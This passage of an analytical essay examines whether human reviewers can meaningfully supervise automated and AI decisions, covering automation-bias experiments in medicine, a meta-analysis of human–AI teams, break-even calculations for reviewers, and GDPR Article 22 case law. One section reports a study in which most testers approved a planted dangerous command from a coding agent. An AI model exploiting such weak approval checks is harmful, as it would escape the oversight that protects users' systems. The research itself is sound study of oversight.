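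A later mammography experiment recorded omission errors as they happened by tracking where radiologists looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. The readers also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time, so on many of these images they examined less of the evidence rather than weighing it and siding with the AI.

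In one experiment, forty clinicians examined 200 knee MRI cases for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Average reading time fell from 14 seconds to about 9.

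The breakdown of the 8,000 assisted readings also yields a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which few such experiments provide. The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of the readings. Clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of those, and they overturned fewer than 1 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.9 in signal detection theory. Clinicians had got 77 per cent of the same difficult readings right when working alone, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points.

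The clinicians caught two out of three errors, so their review was far from nominal. But the conditions favoured them. The researchers had warned them not to rely completely on the AI, the screen showed how confident it was, and one diagnosis in eleven was wrong, compared with one in a hundred for the caseworker. The clinicians also misjudged their own reliance on the AI, denying in interviews afterwards that it had misled them.

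Two newer trials tested advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice.

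In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer each question before seeing the model's answer, then keep or change their own. This made it possible to separate the model's benefit from false reliance on it. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

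Those 23 reversals are 3 per cent of all 736 decisions, but that figure understates the risk, because bad advice can spoil a right answer only when the model is wrong and the physician is right. That happened 48 times, and in 17 of those cases (35 per cent) the physician abandoned the right answer. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician rejected the correction at a similar rate, 36 per cent.

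### Approving the actions of AI agents

A person who must confirm each step of an AI agent's task is a reviewer much like the caseworker. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove they are reviewers in name only, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users are also willing to refuse some requests, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes.

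To measure how many bad commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers rejected only six that it let through.

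Anthropic published the study to support making the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, so a careless click had little consequence for them. Professionals on a live system might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's changes to important production systems. If those reviewers performed like the testers, their review would add little protection.

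People may over-rely on automated advice partly because disagreeing with it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. According to Privacy International, officials who use the Home Office tool also have to do more work to disagree with it than to agree.

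### When people and AI do better together

Some of these people improved with AI even though bad advice misled them. Whether that counts as a success depends on what their performance is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

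People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). So an agency that gives its officials an AI adviser will probably improve their decisions. But if the AI was already better than the officials, leaving the decisions to it might have improved the decisions more.

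Relative skill mattered a great deal. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
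| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. This supports the superiority part of the catch-22 argument. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is also how most supervision requirements work.

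The pattern has exceptions. In the knee experiment, the AI was right in about 91 per cent of readings and the clinicians alone in 87 per cent, but together they reached 96 per cent. Results in the meta-analysis also varied widely, and much of the variation remains unexplained. Its measures of average performance may also understate the value of requiring supervision. A supervisor who spoils several routine decisions but stops one catastrophic one lowers average accuracy and may still be worth having. Most of these experiments did not weight errors by their severity, so they cannot show how often that happens.

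The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). A benefits decision is this type of task. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average (g = 0.19), but the difference could be due to chance. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that more designers try this.

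### The Swedish breast-screening trial

MASAI, a large Swedish trial, is the clearest success for this kind of division of labour. In traditional screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University notes. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

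The final results cover almost 106,000 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial had set out to show that AI support was not more than 20 per cent worse, and it did. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without. It correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading with AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds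 more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The caseworker receives a decision and has to find a reason to disagree with it, whereas each MASAI radiologist had to read the mammogram itself. The risk score mainly determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. If the score was wrongly low, one radiologist still read it instead of two. Because only the riskier mammograms go to a second reader, that reader also sees cancer more often than under the old system, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

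The arrangement did not eliminate automation bias. A radiologist who sees no marks on an image may search it less carefully, as the eye-tracking experiment suggests. Gommers and colleagues compared whole screening programmes, so their results do not show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, or how much of the benefit came from the scores rather than the marks. The trial also did not compare the combination with AI alone. It does show that a well-designed combination can outperform an established system of human double-checking in real screening on a very large scale.

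### What reduces over-reliance

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews of the field mostly recommend remedies without evaluating them, so the evidence has to come from individual experiments. A good remedy makes people better at telling good advice from bad (their sensitivity), not just more or less willing to accept advice in general (their criterion).

Explanations often fail that test. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports a randomised trial with hospital clinicians from 13 American states. Systematically biased AI models lowered diagnostic accuracy, and images meant to explain the models' output did not undo the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores across their experiments. For lay people, explanations can make matters worse. Columbia DBMI's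 *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. Explanations in fluent prose raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right, but lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady.

Cited sources are a more promising kind of explanation because a reader can check them. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who saw no support in the sources for a wrong answer kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support the wrong answer, they kept their right answer in only 8 of 23. Citations therefore helped physicians resist some errors but made them more vulnerable to errors that the sources seemed to support. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that fits this pattern,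 finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

Warnings work better when they concern a particular case. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied its answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Some grew more confident after relying on the advice badly.

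By contrast, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians did better with warnings that varied by case. In this randomised trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The signal gave them new evidence about each case, which a disclaimer cannot do. It also made their supervision depend partly on other models, whose mistakes they would also have to catch.

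A designer can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The knee researchers found a middle range of AI scores in which the advice misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding the advice in that range would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that withholding poor predictions helped when the person was better than the machine, but that showing all predictions was preferable when the machine was better. Both results come from calculations, and real clinicians might react differently when advice they expect is missing.

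The AI Act expects supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, but training has limited effects. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained people about the bias, commission errors fell but omission errors did not. A person who knows that advice may be wrong can check it, but when the machine reports nothing, she has no particular item to check. Two-person crews made as many of both errors as people working alone. The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

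Accountability seems to help when people feel it, but telling them they are responsible has done little to create that feeling. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability demands on some pilots, with no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. BrainFacts describes a similar result in hiring, where stressing that users were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. This counts against laws that rely on naming a responsible person to make that person careful.

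A supervisor who **forms a view first** has something to compare with the machine's answer. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists methods with positive effects, including second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice. In the skin study that Columbia DBMI describes, lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds.

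In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had some of 70 American physicians see an AI's diagnosis first and others give their own first. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 per cent better. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so deferring to it usually helped in this trial. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial provides little evidence about who would catch them.

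Everett and colleagues also found that physicians can influence the AI. When physicians went first, the AI was given their answers, and its supposedly independent analysis contained every diagnosis they had proposed in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases. When the AI went first, the overlap was complete in only 3 per cent of cases. An agency that wants two independent judgements has to withhold the caseworker's answer from the system, and the system's answer from the caseworker, until both are complete. The caseworker would then need time to decide every claim herself, and the agency would lose much of the time that the automation was meant to save.

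### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's worry about operators' fading skills now extends to professional judgement. Everett and colleagues list the erosion of independent reasoning and the deskilling of clinicians among the risks of over-reliance. This would matter to a supervision requirement because, in the experiments on wrong advice, less experienced participants relied more on the automated advice. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Medical students in the skin study deferred to wrong advice more than practising physicians did. Pathologists with more professional experience also relied on the AI less.

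If people acquire this resistance by making decisions themselves, an employer that hands the decisions to a machine may not replace that skill as experienced staff leave. Today's senior radiologists learned to read mammograms without AI, while a trainee who has always seen the software's marks may never develop the same independent judgement. This is an inference from comparing novices with veterans, who also differ in other ways. For example, weaker readers may have left the profession.

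The experiments on wrong advice lasted one or two sessions, and most participants had trained before such tools were common, so the results do not measure the erosion of skill. To measure it, researchers would have to compare the same people's unaided work before and after a long period of working with AI. An employer could collect that evidence by having supervisors regularly decide some cases without the machine, which would also give them practice.

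## The catch-22 tested premise by premise

The research on attention and automated advice mainly concerns one premise of the catch-22 argument, that people cannot reliably catch rare failures. The argument also assumes that laws demand effective supervision, that the supervisor's job is to catch errors, that permitted systems seldom fail, and that complying only on paper is itself harmful. Each of these four assumptions holds for some laws and systems but not others.

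### How much the law demands

Few laws make effective supervision a condition of using a system. Of the 41 documents Green surveyed, only seven called for "meaningful" human input. The AI Act does require effective oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* lists what supervisors must be able to do under Article 14: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. But the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a firm could fairly tell its critics that the law never required it to catch every error.

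That answer helps the firm less than it seems to, because proportionality excuses a light check only where the risk is low, and Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Nobody has settled how much supervision is enough, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for effectiveness as a continuing challenge. Without such a standard, it will be hard for a regulator to prove a violation or for an honest firm to prove compliance.

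Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, define oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. This standard is much weaker than catching most errors, since a reviewer who catches one error in ten and does no damage elsewhere still reduces risk. Firms may be unable to comply for some tasks if the law requires supervisors to catch most failures, but they can comply far more often if supervisors only have to prevent more harm than they cause.

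### Purposes other than catching errors

A law may also require supervisors for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons for placing a person in an automated process and observe that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. If a law exists to protect people's dignity, a supervisor's poor record at catching errors does not by itself show that the law fails. The strength of this objection depends on which of the nine purposes the caseworker would still serve if she approved all 300 recommendations unread.

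| Purpose | Would a reviewer who approves everything serve it? |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors, bias and decisions that don't fit a person's circumstances | No |
| Taking over when the system breaks down | Only if the breakdown is obvious and she still has the skill |
| Giving reasons for the decision | No, she could only invent them afterwards |
| Respecting the dignity of the person affected | Only if a human presence is enough in itself |
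| Making someone accountable | She can take the blame, but she did not really decide |
| Showing that someone has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Slowing the process down | Slightly |
| Preserving jobs | Yes |
| Helping people deal with the system | Yes |

The argument from dignity has two forms. In the strong form, a person's involvement makes a decision more humane whatever the person does. In the weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the person matters because she can consider someone's circumstances or hear an objection. A nominal reviewer does neither, so she does not satisfy the weaker form. She satisfies the strong form only if respect requires no attention, and a claimant who learned that nobody had read his file would probably not feel respected.

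Human presence can still have value when a person only communicates the result. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gives the example of a grave medical prognosis, which many people think a human should deliver even if a machine made it. But the doctor is only delivering the news, and neither she nor the patient has to pretend that she checked the prediction.

Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, suffers when a human appears to have power over the decision but doesn't. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older technology, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who cannot depart from the rules. Drivers waste their arguments on her because she looks as if she could be persuaded. Public debate suffers too, since people who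 believe that officials are making the decisions have no reason to discuss whether a machine should.

The right to challenge a decision can still be effective when the first review is nominal, provided that someone else has real power to change the outcome. For example, an appeals officer with time and authority can reopen a case that the caseworker approved without reading, and the claimant will point out where to look for the mistake.

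Accountability requires more than naming a responsible person. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person can legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The caseworker has 96 seconds for each case, so she lacks at least the time. An organisation can still blame her, but *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that the causes of failure often lie outside the supervisor's control.

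Both the EDPS and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treat reducing risk as the main objective of supervision. That fits the AI Act, whose oversight rule is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, better than it fits data-protection law, where dignity and the chance to object matter in their own right. But those aims also require an attentive supervisor, or a separate person who hears appeals. A reviewer in name only can fully serve other purposes, such as preserving jobs, but these do little to protect the person whose benefit the system has stopped.

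### Limits that vary with the job

The premise that people cannot catch rare failures reliably is too strong. The clinicians in the knee experiment caught about two errors in three, while the testers supervising Anthropic's programming agent caught about one in seven. The two jobs differed in how often errors occurred, what warning people had and what they could see. An employer can change some of these conditions. Green concludes that the vast majority of research counts against human oversight, but also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

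Frequent overrides are not in themselves a good sign. American judges regularly depart from the advice of tools that predict reoffending, often by detaining defendants whom the tool would release. In several of the studies Green cites, judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges were using their discretion rather than passively following the tool, but in ways that made outcomes worse.

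Some failures of supervision come from poor incentives rather than the limits of attention. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes benefit claimants had reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. The EDPS says they had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Targets that rewarded accuracy would have given staff a reason to check the notices.

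Better working conditions may not be enough if the supervisor's priorities conflict with the law's requirements. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A supervisor with those priorities could be alert and well trained and still leave discrimination uncorrected.

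Each form of supervision also has its own weakness. Approving every decision gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Monitoring keeps the process fast but relies on vigilance, which declines over time. Reviewing overall performance works at any scale but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining them according to the stakes, keeping individual approval for high-value decisions or vulnerable people. If the caseworker reviewed only 48 of her 300 cases, she could spend ten minutes on each, but the agency would need another safeguard for the other 252.

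Careful checking conflicts most with saving time when the AI is general-purpose. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which examines policing, accepts that people can supervise narrow tools, because the tool does a limited technical task and an officer who knows the context judges whether the result makes sense. A general-purpose AI model takes over the analysis. Checking its analysis properly takes the time and expertise that the police bought it to save, so the article calls the promise of both full savings and full human judgement "incoherent".

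Reliable supervision can still leave a saving from automation when an output takes less time to check than to produce. An officer can verify a list of quotations with page numbers much faster than she could compile it. But if the model summarises a thousand pages of evidence and leaves out something important, she may have to read all thousand pages to notice. For work of that kind, an organisation usually has to give up much of the saving to get reliable supervision.

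### When a reviewer improves accuracy

Many automated systems in use make frequent errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, then seized tax refunds and wages from people who did not respond. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, and 44 per cent when a person reviewed them. According to Green, Detroit's police chief put the error rate of his department's facial recognition at 96 per cent.

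Errors are hardly rare in such systems, so a reviewer has plenty to correct. Suppose that MIDAS's reviewed and unreviewed accusations were alike to begin with, and that the reviewers kept every true one. They would have had to throw out about 94 per cent of the false ones to bring the share of false accusations down from 93 to 44 per cent. The cases may have differed, so this is only an illustration, but even reviewers who catch a very high share of errors can leave a bad system producing bad decisions. Green thinks governments should improve or abandon an algorithm that they would trust only if people overrode a significant number of its decisions.

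Supervision is therefore most useful for systems that are good enough to use but still make enough mistakes to need a reviewer. How wide that range is depends on the reviewer's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F. Let e be the system's error rate, and assume that every override turns a wrong decision into a right one or a right decision into a wrong one. Out of all decisions, she corrects a share e·H and spoils a share (1 − e)·F. Her review improves accuracy only if

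e·H > (1 − e)·F

which rearranges to

e > F / (H + F)

The right-hand side is her break-even rate. If the system errs less often than that, she adds more errors than she removes. For a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and overturns 1 per cent of correct decisions, the break-even rate is 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6 per cent. Her effect over 10,000 cases is as follows.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Errors after review | Net effect |
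|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 490 | 510 fewer |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 | 205 fewer |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 | 39 more |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 100 | 104 | 94 more |

The better system is still safer overall. With the same reviewer, cutting the system's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent cuts the final errors from 295 to 139, but the reviewer's contribution disappears. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) overlook the difference between overall safety and the reviewer's contribution when they suggest that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. They rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding people to a superior AI made results worse than the AI's own. It did not find that replacing a weak AI with a strong one made the combined results worse.

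A better system could still make the final results worse if the reviewer stopped checking because of it. If the error rate fell only from 5 to 4 per cent and she began approving everything, final errors would rise from 295 to 400. Without her checks, the system's error rate would have to fall below 2.95 per cent to produce fewer final errors than before. Complacency is therefore most dangerous when supervisors greatly overestimate a small improvement.

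The break-even rate also depends on how much each mistake matters. If missing an error does k times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct decision, review is worthwhile when

e > F / (k·H + F)

If correcting an error counts 10 times as much as avoiding a wrong override (k = 10), the same reviewer breaks even at a system error rate of about 0.17 per cent instead of 1.6. At a 1 per cent error rate, the 60 errors she corrects count as much as 600 wrong overrides, and she makes only 99. A supervision requirement can therefore be justified even when supervision lowers average accuracy, if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it creates. The law would have to say, or at least imply, which harms count for more.

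Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that includes this cost: review an output only if the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the cost of the check plus the expected loss from errors that remain afterwards. If every mistake costs the same amount L and each check costs c, the rule becomes

e·H − (1 − e)·F > c / L

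At a 5 per cent error rate, the left-hand side is 0.0205, so each check is worth up to £20.50 if a mistake costs £1,000. At 1 per cent, the left-hand side is negative, so review would do more harm than good even if it were free.

These calculations hold H and F constant, but real reviewers change their behaviour as errors become rarer. The ideal observer becomes more reluctant to override as the system improves, so she never does net harm, but her contribution shrinks towards zero. People adjust less than she does, and some guidance pushes them to override more. Green notes that regulators have warned organisations that a reviewer who agrees with the algorithm too often may not count as human involvement. If a manager responded by requiring reviewers to override 5 per cent of decisions from a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they would override 500 decisions in every 10,000. The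 system would have made only 100 errors, so at least 400 of those overrides would be mistakes.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, describes a hypothetical medical AI called DocBot that diagnoses 90 per cent of cases correctly, while doctors manage 80 per cent. It raises the question of how often the doctors would know when DocBot is wrong. If a doctor replaced DocBot's diagnosis with her own whenever they differed, accuracy would fall to her 80 per cent, and errors in 10,000 cases would double from 1,000 to 2,000.

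She could still help by overriding selectively. If she corrected half of DocBot's 1,000 errors, she would improve accuracy as long as she overrode fewer than 500 (about one in 18) of its 9,000 correct diagnoses. Her average accuracy does not settle whether she can do that, because it does not show whether she can recognise the cases in which she is right and DocBot is wrong.

A human supervisor is most likely to recognise a system's errors when she has information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that assumes blood transfusions are available when it estimates the risk of a treatment. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate, even if the system calculates risk better for everyone else.

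The caseworker is worse placed if she and the system read the same file and the system reads it better, because she has little basis for disagreeing. More time with the file might only give her more chances to overrule the system wrongly. To overcome this superiority problem, she would need a different source of information, such as a conversation with the claimant.

An algorithm can also predict better than a person without being better at the whole decision. Green would leave decisions mainly to an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and the matter calls for little discretion. When a decision requires weighing conflicting aims, he would leave it mainly to people, even if the algorithm predicts well. A judge deciding on bail, for example, has to consider more than the risk of reoffending. She could defer to an algorithm on that risk and still reach her own decision, but Green cites experiments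 in which seeing a risk score led people, including judges, to give risk more weight than they otherwise would.

### Whether supervision rules legitimise faulty systems

Critics argue that nominal supervision does harm of its own, largely because it makes faulty systems look acceptable. Green argues that supervision policies give officials and the public a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt algorithms they should have repaired or rejected. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the use of a "human in the loop" as reassurance.

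Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, so it required warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a tool that may not change any sentences cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to use it.

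Officials elsewhere have cited human discretion to defend their systems. Allegheny County said its child-welfare tool would have "few, if any" unintended adverse effects because staff were willing to use their own judgement. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when people objected. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The EDPS says Watson's providers had assumed doctors would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system.

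These cases show that institutions use supervision to justify their systems, but not that they would have rejected or improved the systems if no supervisor had been available. MIDAS suggests they would not have, because Michigan adopted a disastrous system that made accusations without any human involvement. The state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination only after a class action.

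Experiments on public attitudes offer some support for the legitimation claim. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, and suggests that even a symbolic human role can have this effect. Patients might assume, for instance, that the doctor can explain DocBot's diagnosis when she cannot. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered far more. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a conflicting result, suggesting that human oversight alone may not make people see a system as fairer.

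Even consistent results about attitudes would leave a gap in the argument, because patients and benefit claimants seldom choose which systems an agency buys. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how thoroughly similar agencies with and without a supervision requirement tested systems before adopting them, and how many faulty ones they adopted. The legitimation claim is plausible and well illustrated, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

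Green goes further and argues that even ideal supervisors would legitimise systems that are unjust in themselves. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance and would object more if the technology worked better. But by that reasoning, any improvement that makes such a system more acceptable does harm, including a lower error rate. This argument supports banning certain uses, but it gives no reason to prefer poor supervision to good supervision, or no supervision to either, in uses that the law has good grounds to allow.

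### The version of the argument that holds

The strong version of the catch-22 is false, because a well-funded firm acting in good faith can sometimes comply in substance. Some reviewers catch most errors, and some permitted systems make errors often enough for a reviewer to be useful. If the law requires only that review reduce risk, a firm may be able to comply even when errors are rare, provided that the errors the reviewer catches are serious enough or she has information that the system lacks.

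A conditional version of the catch-22 does hold. Suppose a law permits a system on the assumption that a supervisor will catch its errors, the system's error rate is close to or below her break-even rate, and her employer has given her neither better evidence nor the time to use it. The employer can then meet every formal requirement while she removes hardly any errors or adds new ones. This can happen without laziness or bad faith, and it does not depend on the legitimation claim. Critics need that claim only to argue that, where the supervisor herself does no net harm, people would still be better off with no requirement at all.

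An organisation can also drift into this position. A reviewer who removed 205 errors from every 10,000 decisions when her agency hired her may be adding 39 a few years later, after several software updates, while doing her job exactly as before. Her override rate would have fallen from 4 per cent of decisions to about 1.6 per cent, but the record of her overrides would not reveal the problem, because a good reviewer's rate would also be expected to fall if the system had improved.

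## Bans on "solely automated" decisions and the nominal reviewer

As Green observed, an organisation can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a human reviewer in name only. It saves the most money by choosing the cheapest review that satisfies the law. The caseworker takes eight hours to review her 300 recommendations, but she would finish in six minutes if she spent 1.2 seconds on each. If the ban stops applying after either kind of review, the agency gains no legal advantage from the other seven hours and 54 minutes.

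Regulators and courts have responded by requiring "meaningful" human involvement. That raises the threshold, but an organisation still gets the full legal benefit by meeting it and gains nothing more by exceeding it. To detect a nominal reviewer whose paperwork is in order, a test of meaningful involvement has to measure whether the reviewer relies too heavily on the system.

### What Article 22 restricts

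Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Such processing includes *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as stopping a benefit or refusing a loan.

An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must provide suitable safeguards of its own. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

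A public body often has only the second exception. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), an annex to a letter from the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), notes that the contract and consent exceptions generally don't apply to the tax administration. An agency in that position can ask parliament for a statute, or it can much more quickly put a member of staff between the machine and the decision.

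If a nominal review counts as human involvement, it can leave the person affected with fewer rights than a solely automated decision would. Neither the ban nor the safeguards in Article 22 would apply, because both cover only solely automated decisions. For example, if a lender's software refuses a customer under the contract exception, the customer can demand that a person review the decision. Article 22 gives no such right if an employee approved the refusal after a one-second review, although other laws may offer an appeal.

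European guidelines on Article 22 are meant to prevent this. Under them, an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a "token gesture" (quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The reviewer must be competent and able to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

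Influence is harder for an inspector to check than competence or authority, partly because the word could mean either changing outcomes or being able to change them. If it means changing outcomes, a reviewer who carefully checks 300 recommendations and finds them all correct fails the test, even though she would have changed a wrong one. But a test that only requires the ability to change outcomes would always pass the nominal reviewer, since she has that ability too.

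### SCHUFA and the Amsterdam drivers

The EU Court of Justice moved towards a test of reliance in *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

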